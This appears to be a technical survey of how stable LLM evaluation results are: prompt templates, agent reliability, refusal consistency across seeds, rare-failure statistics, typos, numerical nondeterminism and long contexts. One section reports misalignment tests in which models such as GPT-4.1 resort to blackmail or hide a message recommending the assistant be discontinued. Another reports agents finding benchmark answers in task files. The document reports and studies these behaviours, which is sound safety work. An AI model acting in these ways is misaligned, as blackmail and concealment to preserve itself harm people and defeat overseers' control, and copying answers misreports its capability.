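In an early report, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that superficial formatting choices could change a score by up to 76 points. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as an example of how brittle multiple-choice tests are.

Hua and colleagues suspected that scoring methods caused some of the measured sensitivity to rewording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with their 12 templates, using greedy decoding. They scored most benchmarks twice, once with the usual automatic method and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read each reply and decided whether it matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With Gemini as the judge, the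 standard deviation was 0.005.

Results on the mathematics benchmark support their diagnosis. The benchmark's usual scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and measured sensitivity was about as low with this scorer as with the language-model judge. So a scorer does not have to be a language model, as long as it accepts correct answers in whatever form the model writes them.

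The order in which models ranked also became steadier, though less so on hard questions. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order. For the four open models that they scored both ways, the average correlation between templates was:

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
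| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions. A correlation of 0.50 means that the choice of template still affected how the models ranked, perhaps because the four models had similar scores. Adding three proprietary models raises the correlation for the judge to 0.90, but a wide gap between stronger and weaker models can by itself keep a ranking steady.

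Hua and colleagues also had people judge answers to 50 sampled questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under every template. The share ranged from 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, to 52% on GPQA Diamond. On the other 27% of questions overall, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is a fair description of the averages. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, for example, seven of the 50 sampled questions changed verdict at least once, but accuracy on the whole benchmark varied by only about half a percentage point because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled.

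Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict standard, since one differing verdict breaks it. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.81 for the same human judgements. This value implies that two templates picked at random gave different verdicts on at most 9% of the questions. This pairwise rate is closer to the situation of a user who could have asked the question in either of two ways.

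Janeiro and colleagues provide more evidence against log-likelihood scoring. They trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same texts, in the original and in translation, so that the models would have the same knowledge. At one billion parameters, log-likelihood scoring put the English model 5.3 points ahead on ARC-Easy. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

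The exact words of the answer options made a large difference. Replacing only the correct option with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, while doing the same only for the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Part of this is arithmetic, since any option does better when it gets several tries and the best one counts. Janeiro and colleagues' own method, ParaEval, avoids that bias by giving every option up to six phrasings:

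score of option i = the largest log P(phrasing j of option i | question) over all j.

ParaEval scores each option by its largest value across phrasings and takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer. It uses the largest value to test whether the model knows the fact in any wording, and notes that an average would instead measure robustness to phrasing. ParaEval can make a comparison of two models fairer, but a tester measuring stability should report how much the result varies between phrasings.

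Navarro Carranza's results are harder to attribute to flaws in log-likelihood scoring, because the models wrote out their answers. Each model answered about 300 questions per benchmark, both in the original wording and in a paraphrase written by the other model.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
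| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

These differences understate how many answers changed. Most changes were from right to wrong, but a sizeable minority were from wrong to right. A net loss of 18 correct answers out of 300 could come from 18 losses and no gains, or from 30 losses and 12 gains.

Drift could account for some of the drop. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B guesses among four options when a question has drifted, so that its accuracy on those questions falls from 90% to 25%. Drift in about 9% of the questions would then produce the whole 6-point loss on ARC-Easy. Navarro Carranza calls drift occasional, so it is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but its share is unknown. The original questions may also have been in the models' training data, which the study didn't check. If they were, the lower scores on the paraphrases would suggest that the original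 scores were too high.

Rewording also affects newer models. Janeiro and colleagues cite *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues, 2026), in which rewording that kept the meaning lowered frontier models' scores by up to 12% and changed most rankings.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hua and colleagues make a strong case that much of the reported sensitivity to templates came from the scorers. Their experiment does not cover rewording the question itself, which seems to cause real losses of several points, at least for small models. For either kind of rewording, average scores do not rule out frequent changes on individual questions, which matter more than the average if a single wrong answer or action can do harm.

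A tester can check whether a yes-or-no decision about deployment survives rewording. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, tested small models on four routine jobs inside an agent, such as deciding whether a shell command is safe to run without asking a person. A model passed only if its confidence bound, and not just its measured score, exceeded a threshold set by a simple program without a language model. None of the 112 combinations of seven models, four jobs and four phrasings passed. A few measured scores exceeded the threshold, but not consistently across phrasings, so a rule without confidence bounds would have given different decisions for different wordings. Most of the models were far below the threshold, so their failures were easy to reproduce. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, wrongly approved 99% of the commands it should have referred to a person.

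### From answers to actions

An agent that misreads a request can take a wrong step and base later steps on it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its original 50 airline tasks, which earlier reviewers had found free of errors.

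They ran every task five times. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each task has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 and only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding on a given task five times in a row. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1, and its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

Five runs make agents look more consistent than they are. If p is the true success rate and K the number of runs, the expected score is

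(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

For p = 0.8 and K = 5 this is 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. If C is the measured score, (KC − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias. According to the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the score describes the observed runs and isn't meant to estimate the underlying rate. The website also corrects the preprint's formula, which gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

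Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the ratio of accuracy under a perturbation to accuracy without it, capped at 1. They compute it for reworded prompts, for changed environments and for faults such as timeouts and server errors. An environment change might rename "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and turn 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM.

Changes that cancel out don't affect the ratio. Suppose an agent completes tasks 1 to 20 of the 26 in the original wording and tasks 7 to 26 in a paraphrase. Twelve tasks have changed outcome, but the ratio is 1. The ratio is also capped at 1, so it can't show an overall improvement. To measure stability, a tester should compare success rates task by task and check the differences against those between repeated runs with the same wording.

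Princeton's *Benchmark* results for GAIA show where the 15 agents differ most:

| Measure on GAIA | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of the mix of actions between runs | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Similarity of the order of actions between runs | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Robustness to reworded prompts | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed environments | 0.91 | 1.00 |
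| Robustness to faults | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The 0.62 for faults is an outlier, as every other agent scored at least 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rephrased requests. But their test exposes agents to few faults. It starts a fault on 20% of calls, and in the published pseudocode the test program then tries up to three times to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail about 10% of the time, so the agent sees a fault on only about 2% of its calls.

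Four agents share the highest outcome consistency on GAIA, 0.84. Three of them complete between 69% and 79% of the tasks, but the fourth completes only 13% and is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails. τ-bench shows the same problem with robustness. The tracker's results for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 include:

| Agent on τ-bench | Tasks completed | Outcome consistency | Robustness to reworded prompts | Tasks without a rule violation |
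|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 94% |

Claude 3 Haiku is as robust to rewording as GPT-5.5, but it breaks a rule in nearly two thirds of its tasks. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points, while outcome consistency rose by only 0.03. Robustness rose more, from 0.87 to 1.00, but with only 26 tasks, chance could explain some of that. If runs are independent and each paraphrase is run once, chance alone moves GPT-5.2's robustness ratio by about 0.05 in either direction.

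Results also depend heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.5's overall consistency, which combines outcomes, actions and use of resources, is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* results. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid actions, which limits the effect of a slight misreading. On GAIA, an agent that reads a request slightly differently may start a different web search and go further astray with each step.

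Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. The newest models they tested came out in April and May 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

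Before the final GAIA runs, the Princeton team found that agents could find the correct answers in a task file or look them up on websites that host the benchmark. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked common hosting sites. Such shortcuts can distort a stability test as well as an accuracy test, because an agent that copies the answer will get it right however the user words the question.

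## Testing whether refusals and other safety behaviour hold

A change of one percentage point in a safety metric can be serious, even though the same change in accuracy is usually minor, because the safety metric is often close to zero. A rise in harmful replies from 0.1% to 1.1% means eleven times as many harmful replies, and a test with a few hundred requests could easily miss it. Most scorers also return only yes or no, so a perturbation can move a model a long way towards compliance before any label changes.

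A model is most likely to switch between complying and refusing on borderline requests. If it complies with a request with probability p, the chance that one of two replies complies and the other refuses is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 2% at p = 0.01. A perturbation also changes the probability of compliance most for borderline requests. Suppose, as in the phishing example, that the first token decides the reply, and that a perturbation shifts the gap between the two logits by 0.5 towards compliance. The probability of compliance then rises from 50% to 62% for a borderline request, and from 1% to 1.6% for one the model almost always refuses. Few tests would detect the second change, but it produces 64% more harmful replies to requests of that kind.

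### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change when only the sampling changes. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar dataset, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with five random seeds, the numbers that start the random draws. This produced 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from a different developer than the tested models, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer with caveats, or compliance. Larsen revised several results in October 2026, and the figures here come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

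The study's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's 20 replies that have the most common label. One request for copyrighted text received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant replies, so its index was 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, and counts a flip if even one of the 20 labels differs from the others.

| Model | Replies that refuse | Unstable requests | Requests with a flip | Mean index |
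|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 10.4% | 27.3% | 0.944 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 12.0% | 26.3% | 0.938 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.5% | 11.8% | 27.7% | 0.938 |

A request that the model always answers also scores 1, so the index has to appear next to a refusal rate. Gemma has the highest index and the lowest refusal rate. Larsen's first version suggested a trade-off between stability and caution, but four models are too few to establish that trade-off, and Llama refuses about as often as Gemma but flips on many more requests.

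Many of the flips are between refusals and partial answers. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests flip with three labels, but only 11.4% do if partial answers count as refusals. The lower figure is the share of requests that a model fully complied with in some runs but not in others, and it is more relevant to an attack success rate. In the first version, the least stable requests were mostly for song lyrics and passages from books, where it is debatable what a model should do.

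The flip rate also depends on the number of runs. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a request, the chance of seeing a flip is 18% in 20 runs and 5% in five runs. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

The average flip rate across five seeds at the same temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, Llama's five replies were identical for only 73% of requests and Qwen2.5's for 18%. The scorer, which ran at its default temperature of 1, also added some noise. Qwen2.5 wrote the same reply five times for 154 requests, but the scorer gave that reply differing labels on nine of them. At least nine of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the scorer.

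### How many replies per request?

To find out how many replies a tester needs, Larsen drew a few of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to each request and checked whether their majority label matched the full set's majority label. A larger Llama model labelled the replies for this part.

| Replies drawn | All temperatures pooled | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
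| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The paper's conclusion recommends at least three replies per request, which gives about 95% agreement. For over 97% agreement, its analysis by temperature suggests one reply at temperature 0, three at 0.3 and all five at 0.7 or 1. But the full set at each temperature contains only five replies, so drawing all five guarantees 100% agreement and can't show that five are enough.

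The other percentages are also somewhat too high, because each reply drawn counts towards the majority it is compared with. Suppose a model complies with a request exactly half the time. A reply drawn from a set of five would match that set's majority 69% of the time on average, but would match the majority of five fresh replies only half the time.

A safety test should also record the compliance rate for each request rather than the majority outcome. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, a majority vote over enough replies will label the request as refused, but somebody who keeps asking needs only about three tries on average to get a compliant reply. If only the average compliance rate over many requests matters, one reply to each gives an unbiased estimate, and adding requests usually improves it more than adding replies to the same ones.

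Larsen also estimated how many tries an attacker would need to get a compliant reply. The median was two tries among the 454 request-model pairs that produced at least one such reply. This figure applies to requests that the model answers about half the time. A request with a 1% compliance rate would usually produce no compliant reply in 20 runs and so be excluded from the calculation.

### Running each request a hundred times

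*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrowed a method from electronics, where engineers stress parts so that rare faults appear sooner. The study used 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B first answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark. They then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini labelled the replies.

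In the three-run test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N 0.978. In the 100-run test at the same temperature, the gap between them was much wider, and its size depended on what counted as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Also replies without an explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
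| Also incoherent replies | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B did better in both tests, so the extra runs did not change the order of the two models. Under the broadest definition, most of its failures were incoherent text. Most of Gemma's were replies that hedged or changed the subject without clearly refusing, which count as failures under the scoring rules even if they contain no harmful instructions. The first row is the relevant one for a developer who worries mainly about harmful content.

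Broadwater argues that testing with few runs hides differences between models, but the extra runs can't explain the whole gap between the two tests. On the benchmark, a reply without an explicit refusal earns half a point, and a harmful or incoherent one earns nothing. On that scale, the 100-run results are 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.876 for Gemma. More runs make an average less noisy, but they don't tend to lower it. Gemma's fall from 0.978 to 0.876 on the same prompts is too large for chance, so something else probably differed between the tests, perhaps how the replies were generated or scored.

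The share of prompts with no failures fell for every model as the number of runs increased. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing all three runs in a three-run test, and a 37% chance of passing all 100 in a 100-run test. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Fifty runs of 225 prompts would cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three runs.

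GPT-OSS-20B was safer at a higher temperature. Its failure rate under the broadest definition fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 63%, so a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong with such a model.

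If n test runs produce no failures, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Showing that a perturbation leaves the rate of a rare failure unchanged takes even more runs. If the rate is 0.1%, a tester needs about 23,500 runs before the perturbation and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the 5% significance level. With only 1,000 runs each, the expected counts would be one failure and two if the rate doubled, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The tolerance must also suit the failure rate, because a tolerance of two percentage points would accept a twentyfold rise from 0.1%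 to 2%.

These formulas treat every use as a fresh draw from the same mix of requests. If one request in a thousand always fails and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 0.1%, and 1,000 users who each send one randomly chosen request have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. But a user who sends the same randomly chosen request 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Running a few prompts many times therefore gives little information about prompts outside the test.

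Forecasts also depend on the mix of requests. Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries and expects about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma 3N. This is valid even if failures come in clusters, since clustering changes the spread of the total but not its average. But the forecast applies only to queries like the 90 test prompts, and most of what people ask a chatbot is harmless.

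### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer who expects a million requests may not be able to run millions of tests. They can instead estimate the probability of failure for each request in a smaller sample, measure how quickly requests become rarer as that probability rises, and extrapolate to the full million.

Some of these probabilities are far too small to estimate by counting failures. With access to the model's token probabilities, a tester can pick one harmful reply and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. A reply of five tokens, each with probability 0.01, has a probability of one in ten billion. The result is a lower limit on the chance of harm, because many other replies could be just as harmful.

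Suppose that a sample of 1,000 requests gives these counts:

- 100 requests with a failure probability above 1 in 1,000,000
- 10 requests above 1 in 100,000
- 1 request above 1 in 10,000

Requests become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in their probability of failure. If the pattern continues, about one request in a million will fail at least 10% of the time. Running the 1,000 sampled requests once each would almost certainly have produced no failures and so given no warning.

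The forecast assumes that the pattern continues well beyond the sampled range and that users' requests come from the same distribution as the sample. It will be too high if the failure probabilities level off. It can be much too low if the sample missed a separate group of dangerous requests, such as a trick format that reliably gets past refusals. An attacker would look for such requests, so a forecast from ordinary requests does not replace a worst-case search. Testers can check the method by fitting the pattern to a small part of their data and predicting the worst request in the rest. A successful prediction supports the method over that range, but the pattern could still fail beyond it.

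### Typos and paraphrases in harmful requests

Users make typos without intending an attack. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) applied realistic typos and paraphrases to harmful requests and gave them to several open models. Some replies changed from safe to unsafe, while others changed from unsafe to safe refusals.

When a perturbation turns some refusals into compliance and an equal number of compliant replies into refusals, the attack success rate stays the same, but the danger can increase. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests, and typos turn ten refusals into compliance and ten compliant replies into refusals. The rate is still 20%, but a user who tries both spellings gets a harmful answer to 30 of the requests.

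Heavier typos change the replies more. *Latent Undertow* (2026) gave 50 harmless and 50 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and used a language model to judge whether the replies to the clean and altered versions were equivalent. With a combination of ordinary typing errors, 82% to 96% of the replies were judged equivalent, depending on the model and the type of request. When the errors affected every second word, 50% to 76% were. Some replies changed without switching to compliance. In one example, a flat refusal became a reply that still declined but went on to describe security measures in general terms.

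As with any rewording, a tester needs a baseline for how much the replies to the clean requests vary from run to run. Heavy errors can also obscure what the user is asking for, in which case a different reply may be reasonable.

### Misalignment tests and the details of the scenario

Researchers also test whether AI agents deceive people or resist control, usually by placing a model in an invented scenario. The measured rate of such behaviour depends on the details of the scenario. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two versions of a blackmail test from Anthropic. GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 65% of runs when the secret it could use was an extramarital affair, and in 36% when it was bribery.

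Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied such effects on a much larger scale in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could take what they call unsanctioned action, acting on its own against norms or people's intentions. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. They ran 23 models a total of 628,653 times and varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic factors, which should matter to a model pursuing a goal, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between its goal and the company's. The other six included direct instructions, the date, the amount of irrelevant material and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

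For each run, the statistical model sets the odds of unsanctioned action, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, to

exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)).

Here b is a baseline for the model and scenario, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of factor i at its current setting. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%.

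Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. Non-strategic factors accounted for the rest, but two of the strongest were ones a model ought to respond to: instructions not to act against people's wishes and instructions about when to consult them. The name of the reasoning tag barely mattered. Extra irrelevant material increased unsanctioned action in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's, so an average over all the models would have hidden the effect.

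UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that a stated goal or a goal conflict multiplies the odds by about 1.5. That would raise a rate from 2% to 3%, or from 50% to 60%. Changing the secret in the blackmail test shifted GPT-4.1's odds by a factor of 3.3. The comparison is weak because it relies on one model in one test, but it suggests that a plot detail can matter more than the factors theories of misalignment emphasise.

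Closely related scenarios can also give very different rates. Three of the 11 scenarios are variants of one story about an assistant that handles a company's email, each with a different forbidden action. Claude Haiku 4.5 took that action in 89% of runs in one variant, in none of 1,448 runs in another and in one of 1,496 in the third. The forbidden action is a relevant difference, but a tester who used only the first variant would have reached a very different conclusion about the model from one who used only the second or third.

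Some of the variation came from details outside the 12 factors. In several cases that Järviniemi and colleagues examined, adding scenario-specific details to the statistical model made its predictions much better. In a scenario where a model reviews transcripts from copies of itself, the random choice of transcripts appears to have strongly affected what gpt-oss-120b did.

How researchers build scenarios can exaggerate this sensitivity. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no unsanctioned action in their first versions and had to revise the scenarios until some appeared. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a scenario, each with a true failure rate of 5%, runs each 20 times and keeps the one with the most failures. About four times in five, that version will fail in at least 15% of its runs. If the researcher then removes a threat from the story and reruns it, the rate will probably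 fall back towards 5% even if the threat had no effect. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. They still caution that the results may not carry over to ordinary use, partly because outputs from some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, included suspicions that the run was a test.

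## Comparing stability across operating regimes

For the same models and requests, Larsen's flip rate was more than twice as high at temperature 1 as at temperature 0. A stable region measured in one operating regime may therefore be smaller or absent in another. A change of regime can shift the metric at the unperturbed state. For example, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests in testing might refuse 90% in use. A change of regime can also make the metric more sensitive to perturbations without changing its unperturbed value. A tester who runs only the unperturbed model in the new regime will miss this increase in sensitivity.

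### Planning the comparison

The tester first lists the conditions that will vary in use, such as numerical precision, context length and the number of turns in a conversation. The tester then applies the same set of perturbations, for example ten fixed rewordings of each request, under every combination of those conditions. If the rewordings differed between regimes, the tester could not tell whether a difference in stability came from the regime or from the rewordings.

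Crossing the conditions matters because of interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on another. Suppose a model has these attack success rates:

| | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 2% | 3% |
| Long conversation | 4% | 15% |

Changing one condition at a time adds one point for the weights and two for the conversation, which suggests about 5% for both together. The interaction is the amount by which the true figure exceeds that sum:

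M(both) − M(first only) − M(second only) + M(neither) = 15 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 10 points.

If one of the two conditions is a perturbation, such as typos, the same formula measures how much more typos matter in a long conversation. On the odds scale, the separate effects predict 5.9% instead of 5%, so this interaction appears on both scales. Close to 0% or 100%, the two scales can give different results, so the tester should choose one beforehand.

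With equal numbers of runs and similar variance in each cell, measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference between two cells takes about four times as many runs. The interaction estimate has twice the variance, so each cell needs twice the runs, and there are four cells instead of two. Five conditions with three settings each make 243 combinations. A tester who can't run them all can choose settings at random for each run and estimate the effects of single conditions and pairs, but may miss a failure that occurs only when four particular settings are combined.

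### How a rounding difference changes a reply

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits for most of a model's numbers, so each addition rounds its result, and the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps between two and three decimal digits. FP16 keeps about three, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

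A difference of this size can change a whole reply as follows:

1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is.
2. The routines that multiply matrices, normalise vectors and compute attention split long sums differently for different batch sizes. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the same operation then adds its numbers in a different order and gets a slightly different result.
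3. The differences travel through the residual stream to the logits.
4. At some position two tokens are nearly tied, and the difference changes which one ranks first.
5. The model computes every later token from the changed text, which is a much larger perturbation than the rounding was.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such tie. In one run, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another run of the same prompt, they were 46.64% and 46.65%. The gap between the two logits was therefore about 0.125 in the first run and about zero in the second. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two runs probably differed by a single rounding step.

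In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

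They also explained that the output is random to a single user because other users' requests vary. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces the same output. This corrects a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give, that results vary because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. A language model's forward pass normally contains no operation that depends on this order.

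Yuan and colleagues' experiment is a good model for a crossed comparison. They ran four models under greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and repeated all 12 configurations at three precisions. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy had these standard deviations across the 12 configurations, in percentage points:

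| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

Hardware and precision interact, since the choice of hardware mattered at 16 bits but not at 32. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, so near-ties have more chances to occur and each can change more of the text that follows.

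The 9.2-point standard deviation comes from only 30 problems. If every answer were a coin toss, it would be 9.1 points, so a single greedy run in BF16 was about as noisy as a single random sample. Averaging over 64 sampled runs per problem reduced the same model's deviation across configurations to 0.4 points. On the larger benchmark MATH500, over 90% of the model's greedy replies diverged somewhere in BF16, yet accuracy varied by only 1 point. Yuan and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is uncertain.

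Developers can now remove much of this variation. *CoRun* (2026) lists vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, among those with deterministic modes. In Thinking Machines' test, determinism raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Batch-invariant routines can still give different results on different kinds of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) removes this difference by restricting the arithmetic to standardised operations. Yuan and colleagues' method stores weights in 16 bits but computes in 32 bits. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and at most 3.4% of replies diverged.

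A deterministic server makes a test reproducible, but the model's top two tokens remain just as close to a tie. The server would have returned the same one of the 80 Feynman replies every time, and a tester would not have known that small rounding differences could produce the others. Testers can detect this sensitivity by recording the gap between the top two tokens, or by comparing token probabilities as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) does.

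### Quantised weights

Quantisation also rounds, but it rounds the weights once, so every user of the file gets the same disturbed model. Suppose a block of weights ranges from −0.075 to 0.075. With 4 bits, each weight is rounded to one of sixteen values. If these are equally spaced, they are 0.01 apart, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005 and typically by about 0.003, three times the noise in the refusal test described earlier. If one unusual weight stretches the range to ±0.75, the spacing grows to 0.1 and all the ordinary weights become 0.05 or −0.05, preserving only their signs. Practical methods therefore use small blocks or treat the unusual weights separately.

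Averaging over repeated runs will not remove this error, and passing a test with random noise is only weak evidence that a particular 4-bit file is stable. Because Kadadekar found drops in refusals, testers should rerun both the safety metric and the fixed perturbation set on each file that people will use.

### Long contexts and many turns

One reason to expect different behaviour in long contexts is that attention is divided among more tokens. Suppose one relevant token has an attention score 5 higher than each of n irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is e⁵/(e⁵ + n), which is 60% for n = 100 and 1.5% for n = 10,000. A trained model can compensate with larger scores, but a margin measured on short prompts may not hold on long ones.

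But dilution can't be the whole explanation. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and code. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It still fell when they masked the irrelevant tokens so that the models could attend only to the relevant ones. Length itself, or the positions of the relevant tokens, seems to matter. A tester can measure this effect by placing the same perturbed requests after filler of several lengths.

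Conversation adds another difficulty because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than with the full instruction in one message. When the researchers gave all the pieces at once as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. Most of the loss therefore comes from spreading the instruction over several turns rather than from rewording it.

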